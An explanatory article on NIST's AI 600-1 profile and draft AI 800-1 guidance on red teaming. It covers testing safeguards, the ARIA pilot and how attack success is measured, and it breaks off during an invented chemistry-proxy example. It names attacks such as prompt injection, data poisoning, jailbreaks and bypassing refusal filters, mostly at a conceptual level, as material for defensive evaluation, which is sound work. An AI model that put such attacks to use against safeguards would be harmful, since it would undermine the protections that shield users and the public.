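# NIST's guidance on AI red teaming: the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) and the draft on misuse risk (AI 800-1)

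## What are the two NIST documents, and what do they mean by red teaming?

AI red teaming is a structured exercise in which people or programs attack an AI system, or probe it for harmful behavior, to find its flaws. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued two voluntary documents that advise organizations on how to do it. The first, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1, or "the Profile"), covers the risks of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. NIST published the final version in July 2024. The second, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), concerns people who deliberately use a powerful model to do harm. NIST released a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025.

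*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red teaming" to the US military, which by the 1960s used "red team" for the side that stood in for the Soviet Union. Computer security experts then borrowed the term for exercises in which a team models an adversary and maps a system's weak points from the adversary's point of view.

### NIST and the executive order

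Congress founded NIST in 1901 because American measurement lagged behind that of Britain and Germany, which hurt American industry. The agency is now part of the Department of Commerce. It writes standards and methods but has no power to regulate an industry or enforce a standard, according to the *NIST* page of IEEE, the engineers' professional association. A company can therefore ignore NIST's advice on red teaming without breaking a NIST rule.

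The Profile builds on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a general method for handling the risks of AI systems. The framework, released in January 2023, is also voluntary. It groups the work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). Section 4.1(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to complete several tasks. The Profile is the companion to the AI RMF for generative AI that paragraph (i)(A) called for. Paragraph (ii) called for guidelines to enable developers, "especially of dual-use foundation models", to conduct red-teaming tests. NIST names that paragraph as a legal basis for AI 800-1.

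The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model must also perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Adding safeguards does not take a model out of the category.

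NIST's voluntary guidance was also meant to support mandatory reporting. In section 4.2 of the order, the president told the Secretary of Commerce to require companies building such models to report the results of red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". Until that guidance existed, companies had to report any red-team results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The requirement applied at first to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order did not set a score that models had to reach. Executive Order 14148 revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the notes to the US Code on the legal site Counsel Stack. AI 800-1 was still a draft on that day.

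### Why anyone wanted guidance

The order defined red teaming as a structured effort "to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often in a controlled setting and together with the developer. Under this definition, dedicated red teams usually do the work, using adversarial methods to find flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behavior, limitations, or risks of misuse.

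Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found the order's definition strikingly vague. It leaves open which harms red teaming can catch, who besides the developer should take part and with what resources, how testers should record and report what they find, and whether the exercise is enough on its own. So they looked at what companies and researchers were doing under the name. They gathered six exercises from public reports (Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, two by Anthropic on versions of Claude, and an open event at the DEF CON hacker conference) and surveyed 104 research papers.

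The six exercises had little in common beyond the label:

- **Purpose.** One Anthropic exercise looked specifically at risks to national security. More often the testers had a broad brief to find anything "harmful", and some then kept returning to whatever kind of harm was easiest to produce.
- **Object tested.** Most testers reached the model through an ordinary programming interface, while some experts received versions without safety guardrails. Some early work that went by the name of red teaming was closer to open-ended exploration of what a base model could do.
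- **Setting.** The red team might consist of hand-picked experts, of crowdworkers, or of other language models. Crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Two of the case studies mention red teaming that went on for six or seven months before release.
- **Decisions.** Developers published examples of the harmful behavior in only three cases, one of which came with a full set of 38,961 attacks. All six exercises turned up problems, and none led the developer to withhold the model. Outsiders often could not tell whether the fixes had worked.

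The research papers varied just as much. Sixty-nine of the 104 dealt only with harms whose definition people disagree on, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that hardly anyone would defend, such as leaks of private data. Some researchers assumed the attacker could only type prompts, while others assumed the attacker could tamper with the training data.

The study covers only six cases, found by searching for reports and news stories, and companies choose what to disclose, so it provides little evidence of how well developers test in private. It is much better evidence that "red teaming" had no agreed public meaning when the president made it a policy tool. Feffer and colleagues wanted to keep the practice because in every case it had exposed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to miss. They warned that treating it as a solution to every risk comes close to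 "security theater", and they called for more top-down guidance and requirements. NIST lists their paper among the Profile's references.

### From the order to the second draft

On 26 July 2024, the day of its deadline, NIST announced five products in *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, including the final Profile and the first draft of AI 800-1. NIST staff and guest researchers prepared the Profile with the help of an open public working group. The US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which NIST had set up within the agency to continue the work the order began, wrote the misuse-risk draft. Six months later, NIST announced the second draft of AI 800-1 in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

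| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | NIST releases the AI RMF |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 and gives NIST 270 days |
| 29 April 2024 | NIST publishes the Profile as a draft for comment |
| 26 July 2024 | Day 270: NIST publishes the final Profile and the first draft on misuse risk |
| 9 September 2024 | The comment period on the first draft closes |
| 24 October 2024 | A presidential memorandum on national security tells AISI to issue guidance on testing and managing the risks of dual-use foundation models |
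| 15 January 2025 | NIST publishes the second draft on misuse risk and takes comments until 15 March |

### How the Profile works

A "profile", in NIST's vocabulary, applies the AI RMF to a particular setting or technology. This one is cross-sectoral, so a hospital that buys a chatbot can use it as well as the company that trained the underlying model. It opens with twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

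1. easier access to information or design capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. confabulation, or confident false output
3. dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. leaks and misuse of personal data
5. environmental impacts
6. harmful bias and homogenization
7. unhealthy arrangements between people and AI, such as over-reliance
8. damage to information integrity, including large-scale disinformation
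9. information security, both attacks that AI makes easier and attacks on AI systems
10. intellectual property
11. obscene, degrading or abusive content, including synthetic child sexual abuse material
12. opaque use of third-party components and data

After the risks, the Generative AI Profile lists just over 200 suggested actions in tables that follow the four functions of the AI RMF. Each action has a code, such as MS-1.3-003 for the third action under subcategory 1.3 of the Measure function. Organizations choose among the actions according to their goals, legal duties and tolerance for risk.

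The Profile's working group covered only governance, content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from), testing before deployment, and incident disclosure, and most of the actions fall under those topics. NIST also limited the Profile to risks for which evidence existed in 2024, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced future systems.

### How the misuse-risk draft works

The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), is narrower and more procedural. It covers only deliberate misuse. Its leading examples are weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyberattacks, and sexual imagery of children or of real people without their consent, which correspond to three of the Profile's twelve risks. It also covers only marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools make possible.

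AI 800-1 is mainly for a model's initial developer. NIST reasons that the developer knows most about the model's design and capabilities, can act early, and controls how the model first reaches other people. The second draft also has shorter advice for eight other groups, including cloud providers, app stores, outside evaluators, and the public.

The text has four layers. At the top are seven objectives, each a target outcome:

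1. identify potential misuse risk
2. plan to manage it
3. protect the model from unauthorized access, if necessary
4. measure the misuse risk of deployments
5. mitigate that risk before deployment
6. monitor and respond to misuse
7. disclose how the organization manages misuse risk

Each objective has several practices, twenty in all, which are suggested ways of reaching it. Each practice comes with recommendations, which cover details that often decide whether it works, and a list of documentation that could show whether and how the developer carried it out. Practice 4.2, under Objective 4, covers red teaming. One of its nine recommendations is to give the red team a clearly defined task and a measure of success, and the documentation includes the goal the team was given. Developers may use a different practice instead, but NIST suggests that they keep similar records and document why the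 substitute works at least as well.

The draft's seven objectives begin before a model exists to be tested. Under Objective 1, the developer forecasts what a planned model will be able to do and writes threat profiles, which describe who might misuse it, for what task, how, and with what harm. The Profile, by contrast, leaves out risks that lack an evidence base. The draft's breadth matches its mandate. Paragraph (ii) of the order called for guidelines on red-teaming tests, including guidelines on assessing and managing the safety, security and trustworthiness of dual-use foundation models. The memorandum of October 2024 likewise asked AISI for guidance on managing risks as well as testing for them. In the draft, one practice in twenty is about red teaming, though a few others also involve it.

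### Two meanings of one term

Judging by their definitions alone, the two documents seem to agree on what red teaming is. The glossary in the second draft of AI 800-1 repeats the order's definition almost word for word. The Profile's shorter version describes a structured exercise that probes a system for flaws "such as inaccurate, harmful, or discriminatory outputs". It omits the order's references to dedicated teams, adversarial methods and misuse, and adds inaccuracy.

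The two documents differ more in where they place red teaming than in how they word it. The Profile puts it in an appendix, under the heading "structured public feedback", beside field tests, focus groups, small user studies and surveys. The reason is that laboratory tests and benchmarks may not carry over to real use, so developers need outsiders to check whether the system performs as intended and whether the usual measurements can be trusted. Because red teaming is treated as public feedback, members of the general public can take part, drawing on their own experience, and NIST reminds organizations to obtain informed consent and pay participants, as in research on human subjects. The Profile's fuller description includes stress-testing safeguards as one aim among others.

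In the misuse-risk draft, the red team acts as an attacker. Under Objective 4, the developer evaluates what the model can do (Practice 4.1), and a red team tests whether "threat actors could bypass model or system safeguards" (Practice 4.2). If a tester finds that a chatbot invents a drug dose for a patient who asked in good faith, that is red teaming in the Profile's sense, but Practice 4.2 doesn't cover it because nobody meant harm and no safeguard was bypassed. If a tester gets the same chatbot to give instructions for making a nerve agent, that would count under both documents.

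A red team that sets out to discover flaws and finds none has produced little, but in the misuse-risk draft, a team's failure to break in is evidence that attackers are also unlikely to succeed. The first draft said this most plainly, advising developers who want to make that claim to verify that an adequately resourced red team could not succeed either. The second draft still advises developers to establish evidence that safeguards work before relying on them, and lists red teaming as one source of that evidence. A weak or hurried team will also fail to break in, so the strength of the evidence depends on the team's skill and the time it had.

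Red teaming can also have its older meaning from computer security. Under Practice 3.1, the developer may hire "cybersecurity red teams" to test how hard it would be to get past the security protecting the model. These teams attack the company's defenses and don't need to query the model. A company could therefore cite NIST and use "red teaming" to describe a public event where volunteers looked for offensive answers, a month of specialists trying to defeat its bioweapons filter, or a simulated break-in at its data center.

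## What does the Generative AI Profile ask organizations to red-team?

The Profile suggests just over 200 actions, and thirteen of them mention red teaming or adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. NIST spread these thirteen across the four functions of the AI RMF, so an organization looking for what to test has to pick them out of more than thirty pages of tables. Each action's code begins with the abbreviation for its function (GV for Govern, MP for Map, MS for Measure or MG for Manage).

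Each action also has tags showing which of the Profile's twelve risks it addresses. "CBRN" refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, "human-AI configuration" covers problems such as over-reliance, and "value chain" concerns third-party components.

| Action | What NIST suggests | Risk tags |
|---|---|---|
| GV-3.2-002 | Consider adjusting roles over a large system's life cycle, including testing and red teaming | Human-AI configuration; information security; harmful bias |
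| GV-4.1-002 | Set policies for measuring risk in the context of use, with standard protocols and exercises such as red teaming | CBRN; value chain |
| MP-2.3-005 | Plan regular adversarial testing for vulnerabilities, manipulation and misuse | Information security |
| MP-5.1-005 | Use adversarial role-playing, red teaming or chaos testing to find unforeseen failures | Information security |
| MS-1.1-006 | Monitor whether outputs are fair to different groups, and get feedback from affected communities through red teaming or other structured means | Harmful bias |
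| MS-1.1-008 | Define the uses, capabilities and harms for which exercises such as red teaming would help most | Harmful bias; CBRN |
| MS-1.3-002 | Run evaluations, red teaming or similar exercises with people who know the context of use or represent its population | Human-AI configuration; harmful bias; CBRN |
| MS-2.7-007 | Red-team for resistance to attacks on the system, and to its use in attacks on others | Information security; harmful bias; dangerous content |
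| MS-2.8-002 | Document the instructions given to red teamers | Human-AI configuration |
| MS-2.10-001 | Red-team for leaks of training data and of personal, confidential or legally protected information | Human-AI configuration; information integrity; intellectual property |
| MS-2.11-002 | Measure bias, in part by red teaming with two special types of prompt | Harmful bias; dangerous content |
| MS-4.2-001 | Run adversarial tests regularly, including attempts to defeat provenance techniques | Information integrity; information security |
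| MG-1.3-002 | Monitor whether risk controls work, for example by red teaming | Human-AI configuration |

Only five of these actions call for attacking or probing a system and give some idea of the target: MP-2.3-005, MS-2.7-007, MS-2.10-001, MS-2.11-002 and MS-4.2-001. Six others mention red teaming as one of several options or examples, so a company could follow them with surveys or outside audits without assembling a red team. The other two, GV-3.2-002 and MS-2.8-002, deal with staffing and documentation.

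### Deciding where to look

NIST lets each organization decide where to focus its red teaming, but gives some guidance on how to choose. The organization ranks its structured public feedback exercises of every kind, including red teaming, by estimated risk (MP-5.1-004). It also identifies where red teaming would be most useful (MS-1.1-008). A hospital with a chatbot for patients would probably rank wrong drug doses first and rude jokes near the bottom. Ranking also guards against the drift toward easy targets that Feffer and colleagues noticed.

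A ranking can only include risks that somebody has thought of. MP-5.1-005 addresses unanticipated risks through exercises to identify "anomalous or unforeseen failure modes", such as chaos testing, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest responds. NIST doesn't suggest how to divide effort between known risks and open exploration, which will be an awkward choice for a small team.

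### Security, privacy and bias

MS-2.7-007, on security, has the most detailed list of targets. The red team checks whether someone could use the system to attack others, for example by having it write malicious code or more convincing phishing messages. It also attacks the system itself, for example by prompt injection, which is feeding it text that makes it behave in ways its owner did not intend. An attacker may type the text directly or hide it in a web page or document that the system is likely to retrieve. By 2024, as NIST notes, security researchers had shown that hidden instructions could be used to steal proprietary data and run malicious code remotely on a machine.

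The other attacks in MS-2.7-007 come from older research on machine learning:

- **Adversarial examples** are inputs that an attacker has altered, often very slightly, to make the model err.
- **Data poisoning** means corrupting the data that the model trains on.
- **Membership inference** means working out whether a particular record was in the training data.
- **Model extraction** means copying a model, or part of it, by sending it queries and studying the answers.
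- **Sponge examples** are inputs that make the model use as much energy or computing time as possible.

These attacks require very different levels of access. Anyone with a chat window can try a prompt injection, but a realistic test for data poisoning requires some control over the training data, which a company that only uses someone else's model doesn't have. NIST accepts that some actions suit developers but not the companies that deploy their models. MS-2.7-007 doesn't separate its attacks by developer and deployer, so readers have to work out which ones apply to them.

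MS-4.2-001 adds attacks on provenance techniques, such as removing the watermark that identifies an image as AI-generated. Provenance is probably mentioned specifically, unlike many other targets, because it was one of the working group's topics.

For privacy, under MS-2.10-001, the red team tries to extract training data samples and checks whether the system reveals biometric, personal, confidential, copyrighted or trademarked information. It also checks whether the system can track or reveal the location of its users or of people in the training data. Language models under attack have reproduced sensitive information from their training data. NIST adds that a model may also combine information from different sources to infer private facts that nobody gave it, and that these inferences can harm people even when they are wrong.

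Under MS-2.11-002, red teams test for bias with counterfactual prompts, which usually means changing one detail, such as a person's gender, and comparing the answers. They also use "low-context" prompts such as "leader" or "bad guys", which leave the model to fill in what such a person looks like. These prompts can reveal bias because the model's defaults may be skewed. The Profile reports that when users asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers or judges, image generators of the time showed too few women, people from racial minorities and people with disabilities. MS-2.11-002 combines red teaming with field tests, fairness statistics and hand-checked samples of real traffic. The traffic samples are needed to show how often users see demeaning pictures, since red teaming shows only that a system can produce them.

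### Gaps in the list

Harmful bias is a tag on six of the 13 actions, and information security and human-AI configuration are tags on five each. Intellectual property and the value chain appear once each. No action is tagged with confabulation, data privacy, environmental impacts, or obscene or abusive content.

The environmental gap hardly matters, because measuring electricity use doesn't require a red team. The missing privacy tag looks like a mistake. MS-2.10-001 is in the AI RMF's privacy risk subcategory and calls for attacks that expose personal data, but NIST tagged it with human-AI configuration, information integrity and intellectual property. A company that filtered the tables by "data privacy" would miss the only action on red-teaming for leaks of personal data.

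Confabulation is a more surprising omission, because the Profile's definition of red teaming mentions "inaccurate" outputs. To catch false statements, NIST relies instead on comparing outputs with known facts (MP-2.3-001), checking the sources a system cites (MS-2.5-003), and observing how the system performs in real settings (MS-4.2-002). These methods are sensible for measuring how often a system gets things wrong in ordinary use, but they don't cover cases where a user pushes a chatbot, perhaps without meaning to, into confidently defending a mistake.

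The case for red teaming seems stronger with obscene and abusive content, since a person who wants a fake sexual image of a real woman has reason to keep trying until the filter fails. The actions tagged with this risk mostly concern policies, checks on training data, and filters on outputs, and none of them calls for a red team to attack the filters.

Three of the 13 actions are tagged for CBRN weapons, but none specifies what to test. GV-4.1-002 covers policies, MS-1.1-008 covers choosing where to use the exercises, and MS-1.3-002 covers whom to involve. Other actions in the tables are more concrete but don't use the words "red teaming". Under GV-1.3-003, before developing a highly capable model, an organization makes a plan for periodic tests of weapons and cyberattack capabilities. Under MS-2.6-006, it verifies that the system properly handles queries that could lead to weapons creation,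 and under MS-2.6-007, it regularly evaluates whether people could get around its safety measures. When NIST wrote the profile, recent studies had found that language models were little more help than a search engine in planning a biological attack. That finding applied to the models of the time, and NIST recommended continued monitoring.

The profile mentions AI agents, which can act on their own, only once, in a list of security threats under MS-2.7-001. None of its suggested actions involves red-teaming to find out what a system might do if it can run code, send messages or spend money.

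The Profile also gives no threshold, sample size or pass mark for any of the 13 actions. It asks for "regular" adversarial testing but doesn't specify how often. Organizations set their own minimum thresholds for deployment, develop their own metrics for judging feedback exercises (MS-1.1-004), and estimate the bias and statistical variance in those exercises (MS-2.13-001). A single required number of attacks would hardly suit both a hospital and a model developer. But without one, a company that spent an afternoon on prompt injection and another that spent six months on everything in MS-2.7-007 could both truthfully claim to have followed the Profile.

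### Why a test result may not carry over

Even a thorough test before release may be a poor guide to what happens afterwards. The Profile's appendix warns that current testing methods may be inadequate, unsystematic, or badly matched to the setting where people will use the system. For example, a high score on an exam designed for humans, such as an intelligence test or a professional licensing exam, doesn't guarantee that the system is reliable in that field.

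NIST also applies the warning to jailbreaking tests, one of red teaming's main tools. These tests, in which testers word their prompts to get around a system's controls, "may not systematically assess validity or reliability risks". A successful jailbreak proves that a failure is possible, but a tester who needed forty attempts to produce it has learned little about how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

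The gap between the laboratory and real use is wider for generative AI because small changes in a prompt's wording can change the output, and because people use the same system in many settings. Effects that build up over years or across a society are even harder to estimate in advance. NIST still recommends testing before deployment as a stopgap until more rigorous methods mature. In MS-2.5-001, it warns organizations not to extrapolate from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments", and in the appendix it suggests field tests with large groups of users to estimate how likely a harm is.

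### The ARIA pilot

NIST has tried to measure this gap through its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) program, which puts AI applications through three levels of testing. According to the program's design document, model testing confirms claimed capabilities, red teamers try to induce risks, and field testing examines what happens in regular use. NIST's overview of ARIA adds that field tests can show what content people encounter, how often it has good or bad effects, and for whom. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki of NIST argued that human testers can also uncover previously unknown impacts.

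Five organizations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to a report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues that NIST published in November 2025. For the red teaming, NIST worked with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes public AI evaluations. Any US resident aged 18 or over could join online. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in the exercise, which ran in September and October 2024 and targeted three language models.

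The red teamers' instructions, which NIST (2025) printed with the pilot's results, set three harmless tasks as proxies for more serious risks:

- **Television.** Testers tried to make the application give away plot twists and endings, which stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information.
- **Meals.** Testers tried to get recipes that broke a user's dietary restrictions, as a proxy for risks of personalization such as harmful bias.
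- **Travel.** Testers tried to get confident but false travel information, for example a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. This was a proxy for confabulation, so the pilot covered a risk that the Profile's red-teaming actions leave out.

An application could also fail by withholding information it was allowed to give. For example, a system that refused every question about a television series would violate its guardrail, even though it kept the ending secret.

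Proxy tasks let the public take part without handling dangerous material, but the results may not transfer. Developers have much stronger reasons to train models to refuse requests for weapons than to keep the end of a sitcom secret, so a model that reveals the ending may still refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent.

Even with such mild material, the results were difficult to judge. Trained annotators worked through 508 dialogues and decided, among other things, whether the application had violated a guardrail. NIST counted 185 answers of "yes", 445 of "no" and 111 of "unable to determine", which was about 15% of these answers. Another 223 entries had no verdict because the annotator had answered "no" or "unable to determine" to an earlier question. A smaller set of "calibrated" answers had 49 of "yes" and 218 of "no", a violation rate of 18%, compared with 29% among the uncalibrated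 yes-or-no answers. The two sets may not cover the same dialogues, but the difference is a reason to ask how a red team decided what counted as a failure before relying on its total.

NIST also combined annotators' judgments and testers' questionnaires into scores for validity and reliability, from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. It gave three examples:

| Level of testing | Application A, travel | Application B, television | Application C, meals |
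|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns because each covers a different application and task. Each application got its worst score at a different level of testing. For the travel application, that level was red teaming. The meal planner got its worst score in model testing, so a company that had only red-teamed it would have missed that result. The model test was a script of eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs, one of them for a person with celiac disease.

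The television application seems to have done worse with ordinary users than with attackers, but that result depends on including the field testers' own ratings, which made its score worse. On the annotators' scores alone, all three applications did slightly worse in red teaming than in field testing: 3.52 against 3.06 for travel, 3.75 against 3.58 for television, and 3.74 against 3.56 for meals.

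Three examples are too few to show how red teaming relates to real use, and NIST lists handling measurement uncertainty as remaining work. NIST has still continued with the approach, and its publications page lists a follow-up manual that describes the components of an ARIA-style evaluation.

### Trying out the Profile at CAMLIS

The online exercise was also the qualifying round for an event where red teamers tried out the Profile, held in Arlington, Virginia, during the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS) of 24–26 October 2024. According to Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom work for Humane Intelligence, the event aimed to find weaknesses in each model and in its provider's security, and to assess how useful AI 600-1 was as a framework for evaluating the risks of generative AI. They describe their partner only as an "undisclosed" US government body.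 The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* identifies the event as part of NIST's ARIA program.

Four model owners provided office software built on generative AI as targets. Some of it could turn text into video or answer questions about a set of documents. Kennedy and colleagues write that the organizers chose the red teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the online exercise, while The Decoder reports around 40 participants. Two teams tried to produce harmful outputs under six risk categories from the Profile, then judged how well the Profile had worked as a guide for each.

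The teams found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards in two days, according to The Decoder. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many attacks they tried, how serious the failures were, or how many occurred in each of the four owners' systems. But it suggests that a few dozen people, many of them found through an open competition, could quickly get past safeguards in production software.

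Kennedy and colleagues describe how the organizers set up that part of the exercise, but they do not name the six categories or report which ones the testers found hard to apply. The testers' opinion would be more useful to anyone planning to use the Profile. The exercise was meant to address the criticism that popular lists of AI risks are too general for most red teams to use directly. What counts as harmful depends on local norms and values, so a tester can't tell from a label such as "dangerous, violent, or hateful content" whether it covers a joke about a particular religious festival. Reva Schwartz, one of the paper's authors, also helped prepare the Profile, so at least one person who had worked on it took the criticism seriously enough to test it.

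The testers' findings never came out officially. In *unofficial publication* (2025), a post on a Williams College website, a participant in a red-teaming exercise the previous fall wrote that the group's report on its exploits "was never published", and that WIRED ran a story about the work in August 2025. The post gives January 2025 as the time in question and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions. President Trump took office that month and revoked the executive order behind the Profile. The Decoder writes that the findings reportedly stayed private for political reasons.

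The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. NIST published its ARIA pilot report ten months into the same administration, so there was no general ban on publishing red-teaming results. But that report dealt with spoilers and recipes and referred to its example applications by letter. A list of working attacks on four companies' products would have been more sensitive in any year, and Kennedy and colleagues thank partners who chose to remain anonymous. Commercial caution could therefore have played a part, although neither the participant nor The Decoder suggests it.

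## How does the misuse-risk draft tell developers to test their safeguards?

The Generative AI Profile lets each organization decide what its red team should look for. The second draft of AI 800-1 is more specific because it concerns whether someone who wants to do harm could get real help from the model. To find out, NIST pairs capability tests (Practice 4.1) with red-team attacks on safeguards such as refusal training or input and output filters (Practice 4.2).

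A developer needs both capability tests and safeguard tests. An attacker who defeats a model's safeguards gains little if the model can't write working malware, but a great deal depends on the safeguards if it can. A refusal in a capability test hides the ability that the evaluator wants to measure, while a refusal in a safeguard test suggests that the safeguard is working.

### Measuring what the model can do

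Under Practice 4.1, developers start with cheap tests. A developer might give the model several hundred multiple-choice questions on virology and have a program mark the answers. A poor score is some evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If the result is inconclusive or points to a risk, the developer moves on to slower, more precise tests. NIST warns that cheap tests can suggest risks that more realistic tests then fail to confirm.

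The evaluators should get the best performance they can out of the model, for example by improving the prompts, connecting it to software tools, or fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). Attackers will do the same, some with more time and money, so the developer should account for any extra effort an attacker could make when interpreting the score. The developer should also check whether test questions appeared in the training data, since the model may have memorized the answers.

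NIST recommends testing during training, after training, and once the model is part of a product. Appendix C lists settings for these tests, including written questions, computer systems, conversations with people, simulations and physical laboratories. Laboratory tests come closer to real misuse than written questions do, but written questions come first because they cost far less.

### Giving the red team a goal

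Practice 4.2 begins with a predetermined goal, such as obtaining a complete set of instructions for some harmful task. The goal can naturally come from one of the threat profiles that the developer wrote under Objective 1. If the profile describes a lone amateur who needs help with one difficult step, the red team should try to get that help from the model in a realistic setting. Getting the model to produce unrelated content, such as rude jokes, would not show whether the amateur could get that help.

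The developer should also choose a measure of success and give the team an incentive to achieve it. Appendix C describes three ways to grade a result. If a question has a known correct answer, the grader can compare the model's answer with it. For other questions, an expert can use a written rubric to judge whether the output would help a malicious actor. In a computer environment, the grader can check whether the model achieved a particular result, such as finding a hidden file. An AI system can apply the rubric instead of the expert, although NIST notes that automated grading can add errors.

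Red teams often report their results as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a rate estimates something the developer must first define by specifying what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers have, and under what conditions they work. Two rates with different definitions may not be comparable, just as a two-year survival rate for one medical treatment is hard to compare with a three-year rate for another.

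Definitions of attack success can differ in how many tries they allow. If an attack works 5% of the time and each try is independent, a team that counts each try separately will report a 5% success rate, while a team that allows ten tries and counts any success will report about 40% for the same attack on the same model.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a real example of an unclear unit. Anthropic's Claude 2 report said that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the report did not give the number of harmful responses. Readers could work out the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

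### Matching the attacker

NIST tells developers to choose testers who are able to succeed, then compare the testers' expertise, resources and time with those of the relevant attacker. Even a red team with a clear goal can be weaker than the attackers it represents. For example, a criminal group might spend months on a model that the red team has for two weeks.

If the developer can't close such a gap, it can compensate by making the red team's work easier, for example by giving the team extra access to the model or dividing a complex task into pieces that testers can attempt separately. The developer has to judge how much help to give, since no formula converts two extra months into a given level of access.

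The red team should also know at least as much about the model as an attacker would, and the developer should state openly what it has withheld about the safeguards' design. If a team fails because it didn't know about a feature described on the company's website, that is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

A tester who does the job well will probably break the product's terms of service, and may fear losing an account or being sued. NIST suggests that developers waive those terms for testers and protect them from legal liability.

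Access to the model can range from a limited programming interface to the code and parameters. The developer should find the lowest level of access, if any, at which the red team reaches its goal. If the team succeeds through the ordinary interface, any customer might too. If it succeeds only with the parameters, the developer might still offer the model through an interface, as long as nobody steals the parameters, but publishing them would give everyone the access the team needed.

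NIST also suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside a product. If the team succeeds without safeguards and fails with them, the safeguards are probably the reason. If the team fails both times, either the model lacks the ability or the testers lack the skill, and the developer has learned almost nothing about the safeguards. The product needs its own test because it may add another filter, or tools that give an attacker new options.

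Finally, the developer should consider what may become public after the test. Once someone publishes a way around a safeguard, people who couldn't have found it themselves can copy it. The risk depends on whether the developer learns of the flaw before the public does and how quickly the developer can fix it.

### Why a proxy task must not be harder than the real one

When a goal is too dangerous or unethical to pursue even in a test, the red team can attempt a proxy task, a safe substitute for the real one. NIST says the proxy must be at least as easy as achieving the real outcome, counting both the difficulty of the task itself and any difficulty the safeguards add.

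This is because someone who fails at an easier task will probably fail at a harder one, but the reverse doesn't hold. A thief who can't open a bicycle lock almost certainly can't open a bank vault, but one who fails at the vault may still be able to open the lock.

| | The red team fails at the proxy | The red team succeeds at the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy at least as easy as the real task** | The real task is probably out of reach too | The real task may or may not be within reach |
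| **Proxy harder than the real task** | No conclusion about the real task | The real task is probably within reach |

A developer who wants to show that its safeguards work therefore needs the red team to fail at a task no harder than the actual misuse. The simple tests in Practice 4.1 work the same way. A model that fails a basic science quiz is unlikely to be capable of original research, but a model that passes needs further testing.

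A proxy's difficulty is hard to judge because a simple subject can have strong safeguards. A company might train its chatbot intensively never to reveal a password but put only a loose filter on weapons. Getting the password might then be harder than getting help with a weapon, even though the password is trivial information. If the company used the password as its proxy, a red team's failure to extract it would wrongly suggest that the weapons safeguards were strong. The spoilers in NIST's ARIA pilot had the opposite problem, since they were probably easier to extract than weapons advice.

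A proxy can also be too easy to be useful. NIST noted in January 2025 that the best models often matched human experts on tasks simpler than chemical or biological misuse, so those tasks could no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. The ideal proxy is only slightly easier than the real task. Since nobody can measure that difference exactly, NIST advises developers to have scientific and national security experts check how the proxy compares with the real task, and to use several comparable tasks.

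### An invented example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A developer has written a threat profile of a person with no training in chemistry who wants instructions for making a toxic substance. The person has an ordinary paid account and about 200 hours to work on it.

The developer picks a harmless fabric dye with a ten-step recipe as a proxy. It makes a test copy of the chatbot and extends the refusal training and filters to cover the dye as if it were dangerous. Chemists confirm that the dye is simpler to make than the toxic substance. The developer then sends 200 plain requests about each, and the safeguards stop 188 requests about the dye and 194 about the toxic substance. By this rough measure, the safeguards on the dye are no stronger than those on the toxic substance.

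Thirty testers each get 40 hours, a separate account and a waiver of the terms of service. They start from scratch and may not share notes. The attacker in the profile has five times as long, so the developer gives the testers a written description of what the filter should block and lets them work on each of the ten steps separately. A tester succeeds if a chemist who doesn't know whose answer it is finds at least eight of the ten steps correct.

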